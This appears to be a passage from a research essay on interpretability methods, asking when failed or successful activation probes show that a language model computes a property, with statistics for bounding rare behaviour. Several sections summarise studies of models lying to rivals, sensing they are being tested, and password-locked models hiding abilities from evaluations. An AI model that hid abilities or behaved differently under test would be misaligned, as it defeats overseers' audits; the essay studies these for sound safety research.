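| Property | Less evoking | More evoking | What changed | Evidence for the cause |
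|---|---|---|---|---|
| A character's inferred belief | Story alone | Same story, then a question | Question added, later readout position | Good for retrieval after the question, but no direct before-and-after probe |
| A user's age or gender | End of the user's message | Same conversation, then "I think the age of this user is" | Fixed sentence added, later readout position | Poor, since both scores are near the floor |
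| Whether the partner is human or AI | Label is a code word | Label describes the partner | Role of the label, some names, style of conversation | Partial, since style could explain the gap |
| True answers about chakras | Long conversation about chakras | No conversation | Earlier text | Good that the conversation matters, weak on why the reading reverses |
| Parity of a digit count | All but the last digit counted | Every digit counted | One more written step | Good, since the last digit can change the answer |
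| A chess player's strength | Opening moves | Turns 25 to 35 | Amount of evidence | None, since Karvonen skipped the opening |
| Refusal | Dictionary trained on web text | Dictionary trained on chats | The dictionary's training text | Fairly good, from one dictionary per condition |

The belief and user-trait comparisons come closest to a fair test of context gating because they keep the evidence fixed and add the same kind of wording to every item. In the parity and chess cases, the later input contains steps or evidence that the earlier one lacks.

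### Four explanations of a failed reading

Suppose a probe trained to predict which milk Noor thinks is in the pitcher scores 50% at the end of the story. The network may not have computed her belief, or may have computed it at a token or layer that the researcher didn't read. The belief may also be represented along a different direction from the one the probe learned, which can happen if the researcher trained the probe on other inputs. Or the probe may have had too few training examples, or been too simple, to find the belief.

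*Excess Separability* (2026) therefore treats a failed probe as weak evidence that a property is absent. The failure shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen point.

All four explanations assume that the test could have worked, but Garg describes two ways in which it can't. The input may reveal too little about the hidden quantity, which lowers the best score any probe can reach. Or the label may hardly depend on that quantity, which raises the score a probe can get without it. If Noor sees the swap in every story, for example, her belief always matches the facts, and a probe that reads only the facts gets a perfect score.

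### Knowledge that doesn't show in the answers

A model can also compute a property without showing it in what it writes. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, 1,200 logic problems. Each listed premises and a candidate conclusion, and half of the conclusions didn't follow. The model answered "yes" every time. Yet a linear probe for whether the conclusion followed scored 0.964 on kinds of argument it hadn't been trained on, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

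Even the model's output contained most of this information. The model answers "yes" whenever its score for "yes" minus its score for "no" is above zero. This difference was higher for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one in 88.7% of pairs, but it was always above zero, so the model always answered "yes". When the researchers subtracted about 2.9 from every difference, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

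Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. Accuracy rose to about 82%, but the quality of the ranking barely changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after). The model was already judging arguments without the examples, though someone who saw only its answers might think the examples had evoked that ability. If the knowledge were context-gated, the probe would fail without the evoking prompt. The logic model is more like Maia-2, whose activations still represent threats on the board when it blunders.

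Villuri and colleagues also tested a task that the model mostly couldn't do, checking where a series of moves on a grid ended. The probe scored 0.581 and m scored 0.538 on paths of four to six moves, compared with 0.704 and 0.587 on paths of two or three. Both scores being low on the longer paths suggests that the model hadn't computed the answer, though it might have encoded it nonlinearly.

### Refitting and transferring the probe

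A researcher can test whether the direction has changed by training one probe on evoking prompts and another on neutral prompts, then testing both on neutral prompts. If only the second probe works, the property probably lies along a different direction in neutral prompts. If both fail, a change of direction is unlikely to be the explanation, unless the direction varies from one neutral prompt to the next, and the other three explanations remain possible.

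The refitted probe may also have learned the wrong thing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied a game in which a model knows a secret bit (0 or 1) and should tell it truthfully to an ally but lie to a rival. When the model talks to an ally, the true bit is also the expected answer, so a probe trained only on those cases cannot learn to distinguish the bit from the answer. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to every rival, such a probe scored 0.006 when tested on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, though it also had about twice as many examples. Its score shows that the bit was readable even where the first probe failed. The opposite day example has the same ambiguity, and mixed training data helps there for the same reason.

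Refitting the probe for each prompt can even create a difference in scores between prompts. Jayabahu tested 14 variants of the game's instructions on Llama-3.1-8B and refitted an ally-only probe for each. The refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals, while a single probe, trained on one reference prompt and kept fixed, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14 variants. For one variant, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986 on the same activations, though both were perfect on allies.

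But a refitted probe is sometimes better. In another version of the game, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. Fixed probes from the original game scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while refitted ones reached 1.000. Reporting results from both kinds of probe is safest. Sturgeon and colleagues did this for models that training had made broadly misaligned. The truth direction had turned substantially (the cosine similarity between old and new was about 0.58), but the original probes showed at least as large a shift in the models' apparent beliefs as the refitted ones did.

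Transfer results also depend on the wording of the prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) looked for directions that indicate whether a model registers that it is being tested. Noël wrapped the same tasks in 36 combinations of wording, each contrasting a test with ordinary use, and for each took the difference between the average activations in the two conditions. Directions from different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when the wording was the same, but directions from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37.

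A failed transfer between one neutral prompt and one evoking prompt could therefore be due to wording alone. A researcher should write several prompts of each kind and check whether probes transfer worse between the two kinds than within each. Successful transfer also needs checking, because both sets of prompts may contain the same giveaway words. Word counts alone separated Noël's test set with a score of 0.993. Transfer is more convincing when the texts are very different. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), the source of the original probes for Noor's belief, reports that the directions found in those stories also worked for steering on ToMi, a set of false-belief stories written in a very different style.

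### Scanning positions and layers

If a probe fails at one point and succeeds at another, this suggests that the researcher looked in the wrong place the first time. In the game with an inferred bit, probes on Gemma-2-9B were at chance up to layer 16 and perfect in later layers, so probing only layer 16 would have given a false negative.

Scanning layers and positions for the best probe inflates the reported score, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Scanning 30 layers and 10 positions gives 300 probes. If each performed at chance on 200 balanced test items, the standard error of each score would be about 3.5 percentage points, and the highest of 300 independent scores would typically be about 60%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the actual figure would be lower, but still above 50%. When Noël scrambled the labels that gave a published set of directions their meaning, the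 best layer still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. Villuri and colleagues avoided this inflation by choosing the layer using only the training problems.

If probes fail at every position and layer, they may still be too weak. If the problem is a lack of training data, accuracy should rise as examples are added. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports such a test for probes that predict how a model will handle a disruption to its written reasoning. Going from 2,000 to 5,000 examples changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, and removing any one of three readout positions lowered it by at most 1.8 points.

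Testing for a lack of capacity is harder. A nonlinear probe can find a nonlinear code, but it can also compute something the network didn't. At the end of Noor's story, the activations may contain which milk was there at the start and whether she saw the swap. A linear probe can't combine the two into her belief, but a small nonlinear probe can, so the nonlinear probe's success wouldn't show whether the network had combined them.

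### Blocking attention to a passage

A researcher can stop information from passing directly between two groups of tokens by setting the attention weights between them to zero, which can help show when the network computes a belief. Suppose Noor's story ends with a filler sentence about the weather, followed by a question. The researcher stops the question's tokens from attending to the sentence that says whether Noor saw the swap, but still lets them attend to the filler.

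If a probe after the question now fails, the network probably needed to attend to that sentence again, which is evidence that it computes the belief on demand. If the probe still succeeds, the filler tokens must have carried useful information. That could be the finished belief or just the fact that Noor wasn't looking, and probing the filler tokens for each would help show which. Blocking attention can also disrupt the network in other ways, so the researcher should also test the effect of blocking attention to an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

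An intervention with no effect doesn't prove that the network ignores the information. Prakash and colleagues replaced the activations for the characters and objects with those from a story that listed them in the opposite order. The answer stayed the same because the marks at the drinks changed to match. When the researchers held the drinks' activations fixed, the same replacement changed the answer, which showed that the network did use the information.

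### Steering and deleting directions

Steering can show that a capacity exists even when probes on neutral prompts don't detect it. Karvonen's skill vector, for example, showed that the chess model could already find better moves. Steering alone can't show whether the network had already computed the answer without using it, or computed it only because of the vector. Probing the same later layers with and without the vector could distinguish the two.

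A steering experiment that has no effect shows little. In the version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to every rival, steering along the direction that read the true bit perfectly made at most 2 in 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths Jayabahu tested. In a version that lied because of its instructions, the ally-only direction read the true bit much less accurately, but steering along it changed the answers more.

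Researchers also delete a probe's direction from the activations and check whether the model gets worse. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found that the deletion usually leaves the information in place. Suppose a network stores a property y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. Performance collapses if the model's later steps use the first number and doesn't change if they use the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs y.

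In a small network trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, deleting one direction reduced task accuracy by nearly a third, but a refitted probe still had perfect accuracy. Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe worked. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy this way, compared with less than 3% when Jiang deleted the same number of random directions. This is much better evidence than the single deletion that the models needed the information, although a nonlinear copy of it could survive.

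### When the prompt supplies the answer

The opposite error is to credit a network with working something out when the answer was in the prompt. Wording that is the same for every item, such as "I think the age of this user is", can't reveal the label by itself, but it can still teach the task. If a prompt defines annoyed customers as those who have asked more than once, the network may only be applying that definition. A researcher could check this by comparing the result with the result for an invented category that has an equally clear definition.

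Text that varies from item to item, such as a chain of thought, is riskier. Deleting the sentence that states the answer may not be enough. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) describes experiments in which a second model answered questions using written reasoning. As the researchers cut more from the end of the reasoning, accuracy fell gradually instead of dropping sharply once the conclusion was gone. The useful information was spread throughout the text.

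The layer at which a property becomes readable can hint at whether the network copied it from the prompt. In Jayabahu's game, a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4, while the inferred bit became readable only after layer 16. This delay is evidence against simple copying, but a late layer doesn't rule copying out in general. In the lookback experiments, a network copied a drink's name to the last token as late as layer 56.

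A more direct control is to remove the evidence and see how much of the score remains. Villuri and colleagues did this with their logic problems:

| Input to the model | Probe score |
|---|---|
| Conclusion with its own premises | 0.962 |
| Conclusion alone | 0.817 |
| Conclusion with another problem's premises | 0.828 |

Without premises, the input doesn't determine whether a conclusion follows. The probe still scored 0.817, because many invalid conclusions were recognizable by themselves. The researchers had created most of them by adding or removing a negation, which often makes a sentence less plausible. Removing the premises also makes the prompt shorter and unusual, which could lower the score. But the probe scored nearly the same, 0.828, when given another problem's premises, so the drop from 0.962 seems to come from losing the relevant ones. With 0.828 as the floor, the probe achieves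 (0.962 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) = 78% of the possible improvement.

The average combines types of invalid conclusion on which the probe scored very differently. Some were made by swapping roles, such as changing "Ana supervises Ben" to "Ben supervises Ana". The swapped version has the same words and usually sounds just as plausible. The probe scored 0.915 on these conclusions with the premises and 0.592 without them. It scored 0.933 on negated conclusions even without the premises. The 0.915 is therefore better evidence of reasoning than the higher overall score, though it is based on only 46 role-swapped conclusions.

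As with the belief stories, shuffling the training labels would not have exposed this problem. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines shuffled labels with a classifier given only short strings of characters from each scenario. This classifier can catch some giveaways in the text, but it may miss plausibility, which a language model can judge much better. Removing the premises tests for both textual giveaways and plausibility.

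The same control can make a test of context gating fairer. Let E and N be the probe's scores on evoking and neutral prompts, and E₀ and N₀ the scores on the same prompts without the evidence. The relevant difference is

(E − E₀) − (N − N₀)

Suppose a probe for Noor's belief scores 95% after a question and 55% before it. If both scores fall to 50% without the story, the story adds 45 percentage points after the question and 5 before it. The difference is 40 points, and the question seems to have prompted the computation. Now suppose the text after the story contains a hint that keeps E₀, the score after the question without the story, at 90%, while the score before the question still falls to 50%. The story then adds 5 points in both places, so the difference is 0, and the hint explains the whole improvement from 55% to 95%.

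### From readable to known

Suppose, then, that a probe for Noor's belief fails at the end of the story and succeeds after a question. Concluding that the model has context-gated knowledge of what she thinks requires six further claims:

1. The probe beats the best score that the words alone allow at that position.
2. The question doesn't contain or hint at the answer.
3. The probe reads what Noor believes, not something that usually goes with it, such as the real contents of the pitcher.
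4. The network uses what the probe reads, so changing it changes the answer in the predicted way.
5. The result holds for new stories and other wordings of the question.
6. The failure before the question came from the network, not from the probe's position, direction, data or capacity.

If the first three claims hold, the network has made information about Noor's belief readable. The fourth adds that the network represents the belief in Yetman's sense, and the fifth that this reflects a general capacity rather than a quirk of one prompt. The knowledge is context-gated only if the sixth claim also holds. If it fails, the network may have represented Noor's belief before anyone asked.

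The published cases have weak evidence for different conditions. The probes for role-played users' traits don't clearly meet even the first, because the users revealed so much in their own words. The human-or-AI probe is weakest on the third, because it may have detected the style of the conversation. The lookback experiments give the best evidence for the fourth, but they can't establish the sixth because they didn't show a probe failing before the question was asked.

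## What an empty reading on in-domain inputs can and cannot show

Researchers know what to ask after Noor's story, but they may not know what would evoke a social property in a model that takes only chess games or transit plans. They may probe hundreds of ordinary inputs and never beat the floor. They could then conclude either that the model doesn't compute the property on its normal inputs (the usage claim) or that it couldn't compute the property on any input (the capacity claim). Anyone who wants AI systems that know little about people, as Kumar and Garrabrant do, would like to establish the capacity claim, but ordinary inputs mostly test the usage claim.

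### What each claim requires

The usage claim rests on four premises:

1. The property applies to the inputs, and the inputs contain evidence about it.
2. The test inputs are a fair sample of the ones the model handles in use.
3. The sample is large enough to catch contexts that come up only occasionally.
4. The probe usually detects the property when the network computes it.

The capacity claim also requires a working probe and inputs that contain evidence of the property, but a fair sample isn't enough. We need reason to think that a model with the capacity would have used it on at least one of the tested inputs. If the property is the player's strength, a thousand chess positions with only one legal move give us no such reason, because players of any strength must make the same move.

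*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states the limits of the probe formally. Let φ(s) be the activations in situation s, and p(φ(s)) what the probe reads from them. Then

p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂)) implies φ(s₁) ≠ φ(s₂)

but the reverse doesn't follow, because the probe may give the same reading for two different sets of activations. A probe can therefore prove that a network distinguishes two situations, but it can prove the opposite only if it loses nothing of what it reads. A linear probe reduces thousands of numbers to one, so it loses a great deal. Even a perfect probe would settle the matter only for the inputs it was given.

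### Whether unused knowledge matters

One might accept all this and settle for the usage claim. A network's output depends on its activations, so knowledge it never computes in use can't affect its output there. If the transit designer never computes what its inspectors overlook, it can't use that knowledge to tailor its designs.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because a design can suit the inspectors without any such computation. Suppose the developers trained the model on inspectors' ratings, and inspectors like grand central stations. The model may just have learned to draw them. Like the software agents with favourite landmarks, it would suit the inspectors without tracking them. The audit would then be less independent, even though the usage claim was true.

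The defence also depends on the inputs staying the same and on the tests having covered them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a model usually handles far more inputs in use than in testing, so inputs too rare to appear in the tests can still appear in use. If one input in 10,000 evokes the knowledge, a test of 300 inputs has a 97% chance of including no such input, but a million inputs in use will include about 100.

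Inputs can also change. A city might start attaching the inspectors' past reports to its design briefs, which would give the model more evidence about the inspectors and a reason to use it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes the extreme case for safety tests. If a harmful behaviour occurs only on a kind of input that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of the use, a clean test result puts no limit on the harm.

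A third problem is that later retraining changes the weights, which the argument assumes are fixed. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Tests without the password would show no sign of those abilities. Yet further training on a small number of good demonstrations often made the models show them without the password, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted domain. So the defence works best when nobody will change the model's weights, the inputs are stable, and an occasional exception would do little harm.

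### How much 300 empty readings rule out

To estimate how often those exceptions occur, the researcher first has to decide what counts as a detection, because a probe returns a number for every input. One way is to build matched versions of each context that differ in the property, and count a detection if the probe tells them apart better than the floor. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, chance alone will produce about 15 detections in 300 contexts, so the researcher should retest every apparent detection with new items.

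Veterinarians face the same problem when they want to show that a country's cattle are free of an infection. They usually follow up every positive test until they confirm or dismiss it, which lets them treat the false-alarm rate as zero (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*).

Let p be the share of contexts that evoke the property, and draw n contexts independently from those the model meets in use. If the probe never misses, the chance of detecting nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

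p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 contexts all give empty readings, the 95% upper bound on the share of contexts that evoke the property is 1.0%. If the true share were higher, 300 empty readings in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

A real probe misses some of the contexts in which the network computes the property. If it detects a share d of them, the chance of detecting nothing in n inputs is (1 − dp)ⁿ, where p is the share of inputs on which the network computes the property. Meletis and colleagues give the same formula for an imperfect blood test. The upper bound on p grows by a factor of 1/d, so if the probe detects 60% of cases, a bound of 1.0% becomes 1.0% / 0.6, or about 1.7%.

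The assumption that the contexts are independent can matter much more. Researchers often write a few templates and fill in different names or numbers. If every item from a template gives the same result, then 300 items from six templates amount to six observations, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 39%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the general point that a perfectly correlated group of questions counts as one. For weaker correlations, a common approximation is

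effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between items from the same template. With 50 items per template and ρ = 0.1, the 300 items are worth about 51. The correlation can be far higher than that. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about industrial maintenance that generates about 45 questions from each rule, it averaged 0.90. This reduced the effective sample about fortyfold, to roughly 130 questions.

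| 300 items with no detection | Upper bound on the evoking share |
|---|---|
| Independent contexts, probe never misses | 1.0% |
| Independent contexts, probe detects 60% | 1.7% |
| Six templates, ρ = 0.1, probe never misses | about 6% |
| Six templates that behave like six draws, probe never misses | 39% |
| Six templates that behave like six draws, probe detects 60% | 66% |

Tighter bounds require more trials. By Kaur's figures, bounding a rate at one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trials, and bounding it at one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

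The probability that the usage claim is true also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand, so a 95% bound does not make it 95% likely. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that the model never computes the property and that it does so in 1% of contexts. After 300 empty readings from a probe that never misses, the probability of the second possibility falls from 50% to 5%. If the second possibility is instead that the model computes the property in 0.1% of contexts, its probability falls only to 43%, because 300 empty readings would be likely under either possibility.

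These bounds apply only to contexts in the population that the researcher sampled. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which looks for rare errors on template-based questions, found no errors by one version of gpt-oss-20b on four templates within a budget of 100,000 samples. That is strong evidence about those four templates, but not about any others. Similarly, a 1.0% bound from 300 independent chess games doesn't apply to unusual kinds of games that the sample couldn't have included.

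### More items or more prompts

Noël's 36 prompt pairs for detecting awareness of being tested show how much the choice of prompts can matter. Each pair combined one of six descriptions of a test with one of six descriptions of ordinary use. Noël scored the direction from each pair on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and calculated how the score correlated with the logarithm of model size. Three of the pairs used the same description of a test:

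| Description of ordinary use | Correlation between score and model size |
|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | −0.02 |
| A private, everyday chat | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested if they happened to choose the agent, and less aware if they chose the chat. Of the 36 pairs, 21 had positive correlations and 15 had negative ones. Two earlier studies disagreed about the sign, and both results fall within the range of these correlations.

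The trend was largely a stable property of the prompt pair rather than noise, even though four models are very few for a correlation. When Noël split the test items into halves, the 36 pairs' slopes on one half correlated at 0.78 with their slopes on the other.

Noël then calculated how reliably such scores rank the models. A reliability of 1 means that new prompts and new items would leave the ranking unchanged, and 0 means that the scores carry no information about which model is which. With k prompt pairs and n sets of items, it is

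reliability = V_m / [V_m + V_mp/k + V_mi/n + V_r/(kn)]

Here V_m is the variance due to real differences between models. V_mp and V_mi reflect how differently the models respond to different prompts and to different items, respectively, and V_r is the remaining variance. More items shrink only the last two terms, while more prompts shrink V_mp/k, which was by far the largest term. With one prompt pair and one set of items, the reliability was 0.018. Adding items without limit would raise it to at most 0.021, while adding prompts would raise it to as much as 0.541.

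Noël states that the study concerns the measure, not whether models represent being tested, so it doesn't show that models lack this awareness. Neither does *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), which suggests that these probes may respond to the format of benchmark questions. It used linear probes on one model and notes that the model could represent being tested in a nonlinear or distributed way.

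After an empty reading, a researcher with time for 3,000 more items should usually use it to test new kinds of prompt. Thousands of items in one wording can estimate very precisely how a probe behaves with that wording, but they don't show whether another wording would evoke the property.

### Choosing the contexts

The usage and capacity claims have different premises, so they need different test sets. Researchers should test the usage claim on a random sample of the model's real inputs, and the capacity claim on inputs built to make the property as useful as possible. Success on the built inputs would refute the capacity claim, but failure would not show how often the model computes the property in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the contexts.

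A random sample can also guide the design of the built inputs by showing what kinds of input exist. The number of kinds that appear exactly once helps estimate how much the sample missed. If 30 of 300 sampled games are each the only one of their kind in the sample, then roughly 30/300 = 10% of all games belong to kinds the sample missed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses this count to set limits on the probability of failures that testers haven't yet seen.

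The sample also has to contain the property in enough different places. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether removing features from a model's activations impaired its prediction of associated tokens. It classed 191 features as untestable because their tokens were missing from the test text or too rare there. For 118 of them, the token was the "send" in "Townsend". That token appeared 140 times in another part of the data, but all in a single article.

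As with the mixed set of customer messages, each kind of context needs its own score. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied probes for demographic traits when only a share α of the inputs mentions one. Suppose the probe separates those inputs perfectly and has to rank a positive example above a negative one. It will succeed unless neither example mentions the trait, in which case it guesses. The pooled score is then

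1 − (1 − α)²/2

The score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.595 when α is 10%, and 0.51 when α is 1%. On real models, Hai and Li found that scores fell from about 1.0 when every input mentioned the trait to between 0.55 and 0.75 on more realistic text. They recommend calling an empty result "underpowered", not "unbiased", when the sample is too small or too diluted. The same formula applies if the network computes a property in only a share α of contexts. If that share is 1%, a pooled score could easily miss the property, while 300 separate tests would probably detect it.

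### Testing the probe on a model that has the knowledge

A researcher can estimate the detection rate, which was 60% in the earlier calculation, with a positive control, a model known to have the knowledge. For the chess model, the control could be a copy trained further to write White's rating at the end of each game. Its answers would show in which games it had worked out White's strength. The researcher would then apply the same probing method to the copy at the same readout positions and count in how many of those games the probe detects this knowledge.

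This estimate is itself uncertain. If the probe catches 60 of 100 contexts, the true rate could plausibly be 50%, which raises the bound from 1.7% to 2.0%. More seriously, the extra training may make strength easier to read in the copy than it would be in the original, in which case the estimated detection rate would be too high and the bound too low.

A control can also show that a measurement is useless at a particular position. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how much of a direction lay within a small set of directions related to moral judgment. At the token just before OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's reply, directions already known to concern morality scored 0.40 to 0.47. The 95th percentile for random directions matched to the activations was 0.557. Since even the known moral directions scored below that, a low score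 couldn't show that a direction was unrelated to morality. The activations at that token varied along only about 15 effective dimensions, so even random directions overlapped a lot with the moral ones. This problem did not affect other tokens or other measures.

Passing a positive control doesn't show that an experiment could have detected the effect it was looking for. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion in audio, found no effect in people's physiological responses, although its positive controls worked. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect an effect of any plausible size. The paper calls such a result "a negative result about nothing at all". The positive controls probably involved larger effects, which are easier to detect. Researchers should therefore calculate the smallest effect an experiment could detect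 before running it.

### Evoking inputs for chess and code models

Karvonen's chess model has a vocabulary of 32 characters, which is too limited for questions about Noor. An input that gets this model to compute a property has to be a game in which that property helps predict what comes next.

To test a probe for a player's strength, researchers could take a real chess game up to Black's turn and create two versions that differ only in Black's next move. In the evoking version, Black makes a quiet move that leaves a pawn that weak players usually take and strong players usually leave alone. In the neutral version, Black gives a check to which White has only one legal reply. White's earlier moves are the same in both, so the evidence about White's strength is almost identical. The probe reads the activations just after Black's move. If it succeeds only in the evoking version, the model's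 estimate of strength is probably context-gated. It might succeed in both, because the model could keep an estimate at a forced move for use later in the game.

Beliefs are harder to test in chess because both players see the whole board. The closest equivalent is a blind spot. In one set of games, White would twice overlook an attack by a bishop but respond to every attack by a knight. In a matched set, the roles of the bishop and knight would be swapped. Each pair of games would end in the same position, with a bishop attacking one of White's pieces. One could not tell from the current board which blind spot White has, but a model that had detected the pattern would predict different replies in the two games.

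Such games need to look like ones people might have played. Otherwise, a failure might only mean that the games were unfamiliar to the model, as may have happened in the games with random openings. Researchers can check this by comparing how well the model predicts the earlier moves in the built games and in ordinary ones.

A coding example matches Noor's story more closely. Suppose Ben changes the unit of a function that returns a distance, from kilometres to miles in half of the examples and from miles to kilometres in the rest. The version history shows whether Ana has received the change before she writes the next part of the program. As in Noor's story, a linear probe can't work out the unit she expects from these facts alone. The file breaks off where Ana is about to name the unit in the evoking version, and where the next token must be a closing bracket in the neutral version.

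The researchers could add a control like the printed bus schedule by replacing Ana with an automatic backup that either includes Ben's change or doesn't, then checking whether a probe trained on Ana's expectations works equally well on the backup.

### What light retraining adds

When probes fail even on well-built inputs, researchers can briefly train the model on the missing task to see how quickly it learns. If 20 examples are enough, the model may already have had the knowledge. Evidence from data filtering seems to support this reasoning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on data from which developers had removed text related to biological threats. These models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of such text. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, though the models could answer questions when the prompt included a passage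 with the answer. *DETER* (2026) measures how much further training a model needs to match one trained on unfiltered data.

But learning speed also depends on things that have nothing to do with knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retrained the filtered and unfiltered models from the *Deep Ignorance* project after rescaling some of their weights. Attention multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys. If all the query weights are multiplied by 8 and all the key weights divided by 8, the products stay the same, and so does every output. The next training step has a different effect, however, because it starts from different weights:

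| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Updates to reach 60% training accuracy | Training accuracy after 293 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% |

With rescaling, the filtered model learned as fast as the unfiltered one did without it, and the unfiltered model learned more slowly than both. The experiment used only three runs per condition and far fewer updates than the original 10,000, and the rescaled filtered model still scored 54% on new questions, compared with 60% for the unfiltered one. Even so, a difference of 25 updates in learning speed is poor evidence of what a model knew beforehand.

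Rosati and colleagues also construct a case in which a layer's output holds no information about a label, yet one training step restores it. The layer computes Wφ(x) + b from features φ(x) of the input. When W is zero, the output is the same for every input, so no probe on it could recover the label. But the features are still there, and a single update to W can make the output depend on them.

Fast learning can also reflect something other than the knowledge in question. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, warn that a model may improve quickly at first because it is learning the format of the answers. They propose measuring how much generalizable information the training adds:

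EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n·L

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before training on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's average loss on new examples. If the losses on four examples are 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits and the final loss is 0.1, the model has absorbed 1.8 − 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 bits. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, so that learning the format doesn't inflate the total. They expect a latent ability to need few examples, while a new one may need many before the model has seen all the parts it needs. But the measure depends on the training method, so it doesn't solve the problem that Rosati and colleagues found.

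For comparison, researchers could train a second chess model of the same design on games by a single program at a fixed strength, which contain no differences in skill to learn from. They would then teach both this model and the one trained on human games to report players' ratings, using the same examples and trying several learning rates and weight scalings. If the model trained on human games needed 20 examples and the other needed 2,000, the training on human games must have contributed something useful.

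That contribution might be an existing estimate of strength, or only the parts needed to build one, such as knowledge of which mistakes people commonly make. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar distinction between making accessible behaviour more likely and extending what a model can do. The distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether a model is safe to retrain. If 20 examples are enough to produce a model of the inspectors, ordinary retraining on their feedback could produce one by accident, whether or not the knowledge was there before.
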